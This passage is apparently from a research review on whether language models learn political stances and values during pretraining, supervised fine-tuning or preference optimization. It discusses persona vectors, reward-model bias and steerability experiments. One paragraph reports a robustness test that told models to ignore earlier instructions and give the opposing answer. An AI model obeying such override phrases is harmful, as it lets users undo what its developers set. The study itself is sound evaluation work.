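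This distinction can partly reconcile the Olmo 3 results with the large changes that Bhatia and colleagues found during SFT. In an invented example, a base model supports immigration in 40 percent of its answers, opposes it in 10 percent and is neutral in the rest. After SFT on a dataset full of refusals, it supports immigration in 12 percent, opposes it in 3 percent and is neutral in 85 percent. V-PRISM would record a large drift, with neutral up by 0.35. But if we count only the answers that take a side, the stance is

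$$\frac{0.40 - 0.10}{0.40 + 0.10} = \frac{0.12 - 0.03}{0.12 + 0.03} = 0.6$$

both before and after. SFT would have determined how often the model took a side, and pretraining would have determined which side it usually took.

SFT can also change the direction. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the same base models came to favor Democratic or Republican answers depending on which ones the SFT data contained. Olmo 3's training didn't test this, because its SFT data leaned the same way as its pretraining data. A useful experiment would be to train the Olmo 3 base model on SFT data with a mild right-wing lean and check how many of the eight directions stayed the same.

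Other comparisons of base and post-trained models found more than a change in strength. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared three pairs, built on Bloom, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Instruction tuning concentrated each model's values in a smaller region, which resembles a gain in strength, but it also moved the center of that region. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared model pairs on geopolitical questions, such as whose military action was justified, and concluded that the bias entered in post-training and that the language of the prompt could amplify it. Such a comparison depends heavily on how the base models are scored, because a biased base model can look unbiased if it barely answers.

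Even for Olmo 3, the result depends on how values are measured. In the value rankings in *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, the base model gave safety-related values low priority, as one might expect of a model that simply continues a harmful request. The rankings changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, and less during an earlier round of SFT on reasoning. Olmo's side on welfare spending could stay the same throughout while its priorities on other questions changed a great deal.

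### Adding values to the pretraining data

To test whether pretraining causes a difference in values, researchers have to change the pretraining data and keep post-training the same. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this with models of up to 3 billion parameters in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant, and had another model insert first-person reflections based on it into about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55 percent to the data. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on them throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining. A second was trained on the same reflections only in the final part of pretraining, and a third was never trained on them. All the models then went through identical SFT.

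The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas with two options. In one, an AI system finds that someone fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report it. The model trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other two ranked learning and creativity highest. It also chose the risky option less often, with a rate 18 points lower than the model trained without reflections and 19 points lower than the one trained on them late.

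The models differed only in their pretraining, so this comparison is much better evidence than a correlation. It shows that identical SFT doesn't erase every difference pretraining creates. Changing the share of safety examples in the SFT data from 0 to 60 percent had little effect on the result.

SFT still determined whether the difference appeared. The SFT prompts came mostly from WildChat, the dataset that Bhatia and colleagues used, but a model had rewritten the answers to fit the constitution. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers instead, the advantage on the dilemmas did not appear. So a model can acquire a value in pretraining that shows after SFT on one dataset but not after SFT on another. Testing only the finished assistant would miss the value in the second case.

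Minder and colleagues' conclusion that post-training can't install values a model did not learn in pretraining is too strong. They tested one kind of SFT on fairly small models, and Liu and colleagues gave models a partisan lean through SFT alone, at least on survey questions. The advantage on the dilemmas was also small among models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, which all had similar value priorities. The advantage may keep growing in larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

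The reflections also all came from one consistent character, deliberately marked with the same special token that later introduced the assistant's answers. Ordinary pretraining data contain many writers who disagree about immigration, none of them marked as the assistant. The dilemmas did not cover policy issues, and the researchers scored the probability the model gave each option rather than free-text answers, so the results don't show how such a model would discuss abortion with a user.

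### Traits that form early in pretraining

Language models seem to learn to simulate many personas during pretraining. In this research, a persona is a set of traits that makes a speaker's behavior predictable. On one account, post-training then selects one of these personas as the assistant.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor in 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3. For each trait, they prompted every checkpoint to continue text about a character with the trait and one with the opposite trait. They kept only coherent continuations that expressed the intended character, and recorded the model's activations as it generated them. The persona vector $v$ is the average activation for the trait minus the average for its opposite.

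To test a vector, the researchers added it to the model's activations $h$ at one layer while the model answered neutral prompts:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength of the push. If the answers then show more of the trait, the vector captures something the model uses.

Working trait vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Evil was close to its full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end. The vectors kept changing during pretraining, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 would mean the same direction. Even so, vectors from early checkpoints could push the fully post-trained assistant toward the trait. Apertus, a multilingual model, showed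 broadly the same pattern from its first available checkpoint, at 1.4 percent of pretraining.

This supports the view that post-training works with material from pretraining, but it doesn't show that pretraining determines the assistant's character. A base model can have a vector for evil without being evil, and it also has to represent the opposite to continue ordinary stories. Likewise, a model might have a direction that separates left-wing from right-wing writing, but we would still need to know where the assistant's answers fall along it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that post-training only tunes the "volume" of a persona, but for stances, the volume is most of what a user notices.

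They also found a larger role for preference optimization than Bhatia and colleagues did. After SFT, only the impoliteness vector had less effect, and the vectors for evil and sycophancy weakened mainly after DPO. However, these results measure how easily the researchers could push the model toward a trait, not how often it shows the trait unprompted, and none of the four traits is a political stance.

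### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

Pretraining can also affect preference optimization through the reward model, which developers usually build from an existing language model. Any bias toward particular values in that language model may carry over into the reward model's scores.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by Christian, Thompson and colleagues, tests this with ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and others on Gemma. The researchers gave each model 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing, and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, or pursuing individual goals ("success", "skills"), and with communion, or forming relationships ("love", "friends").

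When the question was about the greatest thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which rules out simple familiarity with certain words as the explanation. The two families' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a medium effect. Both families gave high scores to communion words. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

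One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the language models. The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models gave to 82 agency and communion nouns, both before and after instruction tuning. The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. The PPO solution implies that, for any two models, some reward would turn one into the other, and that this reward depends on the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Because that ratio can be huge for tokens neither model would ever use, they weighted it by the average probability:

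$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. If Gemma gave "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and Llama gave it 0.45, the score would be 0.55. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama would score almost zero. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

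### How much preference data it takes to shrink the difference

The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and preference data for both. They used about 77,000 pairs from one dataset, and between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. In the run with 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first 4,000 steps, roughly a third of training, and then stopped narrowing.

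Training on more preference pairs narrowed the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove it. The source of the data made little difference. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma even after more than 630,000 pairs. Those models were trained with an extra term that preserves the original language model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases too.

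These reward models started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so they could have inherited some of the difference from post-training. The pretrained models show a matching pattern, which makes pretraining a likely source, but the experiment doesn't measure how much each stage contributed. Training reward models directly from the pretrained versions would help separate the effects of the two stages.

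Even a small bias inherited from pretraining could affect PPO. At the optimum of the PPO objective, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times $e^{r/\beta}$, and pretraining can influence both factors. The reference model retains any lean that survived SFT, and the reward $r$ may add another from the language model that the reward model was built from. Suppose the reward model scores answers that support immigration 0.1 higher than answers that oppose it, which means it predicts that the supportive answer would be preferred only 52.5 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, as in the PPO experiments of Bhatia and colleagues, this would multiply the odds of support over opposition by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Actual PPO runs may stop well short of that. DPO has no separate reward model, so a lean from pretraining could enter only through the reference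 model.

The reward model that Bhatia and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback learned from about 61,000 pairs, fewer than the roughly 100,000 that Christian and colleagues found necessary, so it could have kept some bias from the underlying language model. But a preference for agency or communion doesn't directly imply a position on a policy. Supporters of abortion rights and supporters of gun rights both appeal to freedom, and love of family can lead people to opposite views on immigration. Christian and colleagues did not score answers on such issues, so we can't use their figure to estimate how much preference data would remove a reward model's political lean.

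## What stance measurements can show about where values are learned

When a model's answers on immigration change during SFT, it is natural to conclude that the model learned its position there. That conclusion rests on two premises:

1. The model's stance changed during SFT.
2. Nothing apart from SFT could have caused the change.

The first premise is doubtful for base models because they often don't answer the question. The gap Bhatia and colleagues found between the WildChat and Alpaca models is more reliable evidence.

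Testing the second premise requires a control for meaningless changes. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested whether models acting as fact-checkers are more likely to call a claim false when the person who posted it has a lower-status job, such as line cook. They also gave the posters irrelevant details, such as a star sign and a favorite color. Training sometimes changed models' reactions to the color as much as their reactions to the job. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore counted a job effect only if it exceeded the typical change in reactions to irrelevant details. For immigration, a comparable control would be a question on which no training data should favor either answer, such as whether a town should paint its buses red or blue.

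### Causes and origins

Even if both premises are true, they show only that SFT caused the change. A training stage can change how a model answers even if the model learned the position in a different stage.

Suppose two base models differ only in that model B read more writing in favor of immigration. Each then goes through SFT on one of two datasets, and we measure the probability that it supports immigration:

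| | SFT on refusals | SFT on direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Base model B | 0.05 | 0.70 |

A researcher who has only model B will find that changing the SFT data changes support by 0.65, and may conclude that SFT sets the stance. One who fine-tunes only on the direct answers will find that changing the base model changes support by 0.40. With only refusals, pretraining seems to have no effect. Neither stage accounts for a fixed share of the stance, because the effect of each depends on the other. The experiments by Minder and colleagues include a real case, in which a value from pretraining appeared after SFT on one set of answers but not on another.

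A model can also acquire different attitudes at different training stages. Meta and the developers of Tülu 3 both post-trained the Llama 3.1 70B base model. AlDahoul and Zaki found that suspicion of posters with lower-status jobs grew in the Tülu 3 version but not in Meta's. The effect was under one percentage point, but it followed the post-training recipe, since it also appeared in OLMo 2 32B, which has a different base model and a recipe derived from Tülu 3.

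Party labels gave the opposite pattern, in which the effect varied with the base model. Both versions of Llama became more inclined to doubt posters who called themselves proud Republicans than those who called themselves proud Democrats, while OLMo 2 moved the other way. This result comes from a secondary analysis of 552 claims, so it is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to expect a single answer for all of a model's values.

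### Four changes that can look alike

A change in stance during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could mean that the training taught the model to answer at all, taught it to refuse, brought out a lean it already had, or gave it a new one. The table gives invented results for 100 answers about immigration.

| | Support | Oppose | Balanced | Refusal | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24 | 8 | 28 | 0 | 40 |
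| Learned to answer | 40 | 13 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned to refuse | 12 | 4 | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| Existing lean brought out | 85 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| New lean created | 85 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

If the model only learned to answer, support rises by 16 points, but the ratio of supportive to opposing answers stays at three to one. In that case, SFT on only cooking and programming should have the same effect, and so should showing the base model a few answered questions on unrelated subjects before asking about immigration.

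Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this possibility in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. They gave OLMo 2 models an adjective with an instruction such as "state its antonym", then copied the activations from the end of the instruction into a run with the adjective but no instruction. This made the right answer more likely. They report that the base model already forms such representations of a task, but that only instruction-tuned models can use them to select how to process the question. However, naming an antonym is very different from giving an opinion. They also describe the DPO checkpoint as having had no SFT, whereas Goodfire's experiments started OLMo 2's DPO from the SFT checkpoint, so their comparison probably can't separate the effects of the two methods.

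If the model learned to refuse, it should also start refusing questions on other sensitive subjects. Among the answers that still take a side, the ratio should remain three to one, and the model may still write a good speech for either side on request. V-PRISM counts refusals and failures to answer as neutral, so it would show only that neutral answers had risen from 68 to 84.

The last two rows are identical because counting answers cannot show whether SFT brought out an existing lean or created one. If SFT brought it out, the base model should already favor immigration when given a few unrelated examples of how to answer. SFT data with no political content should also produce an assistant that favors immigration, and a few supportive examples should strengthen the lean more easily than the same number of opposing ones reverse it. If SFT created the lean, its direction should follow the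 SFT data even when the base models lean differently, and rewriting the relevant examples should change it. Liu and colleagues produced both Democratic and Republican models from the same base, which shows that SFT can create a lean on survey questions. Ordinary SFT data, which nobody has sorted by party, may still mostly bring out an existing lean.

### Evidence from inside the models

A model that always gives balanced answers could have no political lean or a suppressed one. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) tried to tell which by examining the activations of Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's post-training, which combined SFT and DPO. Tam trained a simple classifier on the post-trained model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam then ran 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America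 should be...", through both models.

The base model often wrote as an advocate. It wrote that abortion access was "a right, not a privilege", but also that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The post-trained model described several perspectives instead. Its scores along the partisan direction ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, compared with −0.50 to 1.25 for the base model.

Tam also identified five internal features that respond to partisan policy content. Some were occasionally active in the base model, but none was active in the post-trained model on any of the 84 prompts. Artificially activating two of them made the base model's political text more partisan but left the post-trained model's text balanced. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it. If so, a model's neutrality on immigration would be more like a learned refusal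 than a new moderate view.

"Disconnected" is probably too strong. Tam reports that earlier work reversed the post-trained model's stances by pushing it along the whole partisan direction instead of a single feature. The base model's scores are also hard to interpret because the direction came from the post-trained model, and one prompt, about the Heritage Foundation, accounts for more than a quarter of their variance. Tam compared only the first and last checkpoints, so the result can't be attributed to SFT or DPO specifically.

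It's also easy to mistake a model's knowledge of politics for a political lean. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) reports that a classifier reading the same model's activations scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time. When asked directly, the model identified the party correctly for only 64.4 percent of tweets. Much of what the model represents is therefore missing from its answers, but being able to recognize a Republican's tweet doesn't mean the model favors Republicans.

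AlDahoul and Zaki came closer to separating the stages by testing four checkpoints of OLMo 2 32B. For each claim, they varied only the poster's job and measured how much more the model tended to answer "false" when the job was lower-status. The difference was −0.009 in the base model, 0.010 after SFT and 0.014 at the end of training, on a scale where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points. Most of the change came at SFT, which moved the model from slightly favoring lower-status posters to slightly disfavoring them.

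A classifier could read the poster's job from the activations almost perfectly at every stage, so the change was in how the model used that information. In the base model's later layers, the direction for a lower-status job pointed partly away from the direction for a false claim, with a cosine similarity of −0.24. After SFT, that opposition was gone, and adding the job direction to the activations pushed the model toward "false" instead of toward "true" as before.

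In this case, SFT reused a representation from pretraining but reversed the base model's disposition, so it partly drew on what the model had already learned and partly created something new. Stances on immigration could form in the same way. A base model has to recognize arguments for and against immigration to predict ordinary text, and SFT could then tie one set of arguments to the assistant's own answers.

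Locating the stage didn't reveal the cause. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 conversations in the SFT data and found no source that paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies. They suspect the cause is spread thinly across the dataset.

### The default answer and the range of positions

V-PRISM measures a model's default answer, the one it gives when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular perspective, rather than the range of positions it can take on request. Two models might both be neutral on immigration in 85 percent of their answers, yet only one might be able to write a convincing case for closing the border when a student preparing for a debate asks for one.

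Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured both while training models toward one side of a value. Their 2,953 questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. Each question belongs to one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of each dimension, using 1,417 of the questions, and tested it on the rest. The test questions included every question about work or family, so neither subject appeared in the training questions.

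They used three measures:

- the default, or how often the model chooses the trained side when the prompt is neutral
- steerability, or the share of questions on which it follows an instruction to take one side and also follows an instruction to take the other
- recognition, or the share on which it correctly identifies which option expresses each side

SFT on Llama 3.1 raised the default from 50 to 100 percent, averaged over the twelve copies. Steerability fell from 88 to 0.9 percent and recognition from 76 to 11 percent. Random choices would score about 25 percent on either measure. The models scored lower because they chose the trained side whatever the instruction was, not because they had become confused. The results were almost the same on work and family questions.

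The next table compares methods. Dierking and colleagues also used reward-based training with a penalty for departing from the starting model. They report the inverse of the usual penalty coefficient $\beta$, but the table lists $\beta$ itself, so a larger value means a stronger penalty.

| Method and model | $\beta$ | Default after training | Steerability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Llama 3.1 | None | 100% | 0.9% |
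| Reward-based, Llama 3.1 | 0.001 | 92% | Declined faster |
| Reward-based, Llama 3.1 | 0.2 | 52% | Declined more slowly |
| DPO, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | Nearly complete shift | Below 25% |
| DPO, GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | Nearly complete shift | Above 80% |

The last row shows that a model's default stance can change almost completely while most of its range remains. The two DPO rows are also evidence against the report by Bhatia and colleagues that a smaller $\beta$ produces less drift.

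Dierking and colleagues' comparison between SFT and reward-based training is unusually fair because both started from the same Llama model and used the same questions, learning rate and number of updates. SFT moved the default stance further, but reward-based training with a weak penalty came close, and its effect was much larger than PPO's on the mostly neutral models of Bhatia and colleagues. One likely reason is that Dierking and colleagues calculated the expected reward exactly from the probabilities of the two options instead of sampling answers, so training could make an option more likely even if the model would almost never have written it. Their learning rate was also 14 times as high. DPO is harder to compare because they ran it only on GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI had already post-trained.

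Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the loss of range. At a late SFT checkpoint, the Llama models followed both instructions on only 0.7 percent of questions. When the researchers removed the options and asked the models to argue for the side they weren't trained on, a judge gave the answers an average of 4.89 on a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is full compliance. The trained models could still argue for that side, though less strongly than the starting model, which scored 6.28.

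Dierking and colleagues also restored the lost range easily, by training the final SFT models only to identify which option expressed which side. Steerability rose to 95 percent and recognition to 94 percent, while the default stayed at 90 percent. The other side's position had therefore become hard to elicit but had not been erased. They acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

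A smaller experiment used political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. SFT toward one group raised the default to 93 percent, but steerability fell only from 46 to 31 percent. Recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent, so at least on politics, the results don't fit the idea that models become harder to steer because they stop recognizing the other side.

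When a model's stance on immigration shifts during SFT, measuring the range of positions it can still present arguments for would help distinguish the explanations for the shift. If it can still argue both sides well, SFT has mainly changed which of its existing positions it presents first. Researchers could test this by adding two prompts to each V-PRISM question at every checkpoint, one asking for the case in favor and one for the case against.

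### Equal scores and flat curves

Models with the same stance score can also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers. In one of their stability tests, Liu and colleagues told two-stage models that had ended up neutral to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing party's answer. This flipped 58 percent of the relevant answers in models that were neutral after the first stage, but only 7 percent in those that were Republican after it and 5 percent in those that were Democratic.

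A flat curve is just as ambiguous. The data may have contained no contrast, as with preference pairs whose answers take the same side, or the training may have been too light to change the stance. In the reward-based runs by Dierking and colleagues, the default ended at 52 percent with a strong penalty and 92 percent with a weak one, although the questions, preferences and number of updates were the same. Someone who ran only the strong-penalty version could have concluded that reward-based training does not change values. The amount of agreement in the preference data also mattered. With the weak penalty, a 75–25 majority moved the default as far as unanimous preferences did, but a 55–45 majority moved it only to 70 percent.

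A model's default can stay the same while training changes other things about the model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reward-based training left the default at 57 percent, but the score for following instructions in free text fell from 6.28 to 4.31. Part of that drop was probably general damage, since nearly a third of these models' free-text answers were malformed. In OLMo 2 32B, AlDahoul and Zaki describe the job gap as staying level after SFT. The effect of pushing along the internal job direction, however, grew from 0.005 after SFT to 0.009 after DPO and 0.011 at the end of training. Preference optimization seems to have strengthened the association without changing the answers much.

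Before concluding that a training stage doesn't change a model's stances, researchers should show that their setup could have detected a change. AlDahoul and Zaki required each model to doubt posters with a record of false claims before they interpreted its reaction to posters' jobs, and five of the eleven models they tried failed this or another basic check. Researchers studying preference optimization could run a similar control by adding preference pairs that consistently favor one side of a trivial question, such as what color buses should be. If the model doesn't learn even that preference, its unchanged stance on immigration is only weak evidence that preference optimization can't change stances.

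### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing piece is the order of the stages. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, SFT always came first, so a stance that survives DPO could owe its persistence to SFT or simply to being learned first. Training a model toward support in one stage and opposition in the next, in both orders, would separate these possibilities:

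| Order | SFT dominates | First stage dominates | Last stage dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT for support, then DPO for opposition | Support | Support | Opposition |
| DPO for support, then SFT for opposition | Opposition | Support | Opposition |

Only the second order distinguishes the first two explanations, and it would need a short round of neutral SFT beforehand.

Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Liu and colleagues swapped the order of DPO and GRPO but did not move SFT. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, applied DPO directly to base models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, and separately to SFT and fully post-trained versions. They selected preference pairs in which only one answer expressed a chosen value, such as empathy or honesty, and marked that answer as preferred. Their work shows that preference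 optimization can be done without a preceding SFT stage, but neither study followed DPO with SFT. Arora and colleagues also measured which values the answers expressed rather than which side they took.

Using the same opinions for SFT and preference optimization is easier, as both Liu and colleagues and Dierking and colleagues did. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) makes a related comparison for 52 combinations of a base model and a social group. It plots how much more DPO aligned a model with the group than SFT did against how much each method disturbed the model's other behavior. This is sensible because a method that moves a stance further may simply have changed the whole model more.

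Dierking and colleagues matched the learning rate and the amount of data when they compared methods on Llama. This is only a first step toward equal training, because one method can still change a model much more than another. It would be fairer to compare checkpoints that have changed by the same amount on unrelated prompts.

Researchers could also adapt the pretraining experiment by Minder and colleagues to political stances. They could add pro-immigration writing to one pretraining dataset and anti-immigration writing to another, then fine-tune both models on several SFT datasets containing refusals, direct answers on both sides, or nonpolitical material. This would produce a version of the two-by-two table above with real data.

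Measuring the model's activations at every checkpoint would make all of these experiments more informative. AlDahoul and Zaki's method would need few changes. Researchers would find the direction that separates answers for and against immigration in the base model, push along it at each stage, and record how much the answers move. If SFT had mainly taught the model to refuse, the direction should remain, but pushing along it should change the answers less. If SFT had brought out an existing lean, the base model's activations should already fall toward one side when it answers as an assistant. After exploring their data, AlDahoul and Zaki fixed their predictions before testing 400 new claims. That precaution matters here because a model has thousands of internal directions, and some will appear to track immigration by chance.
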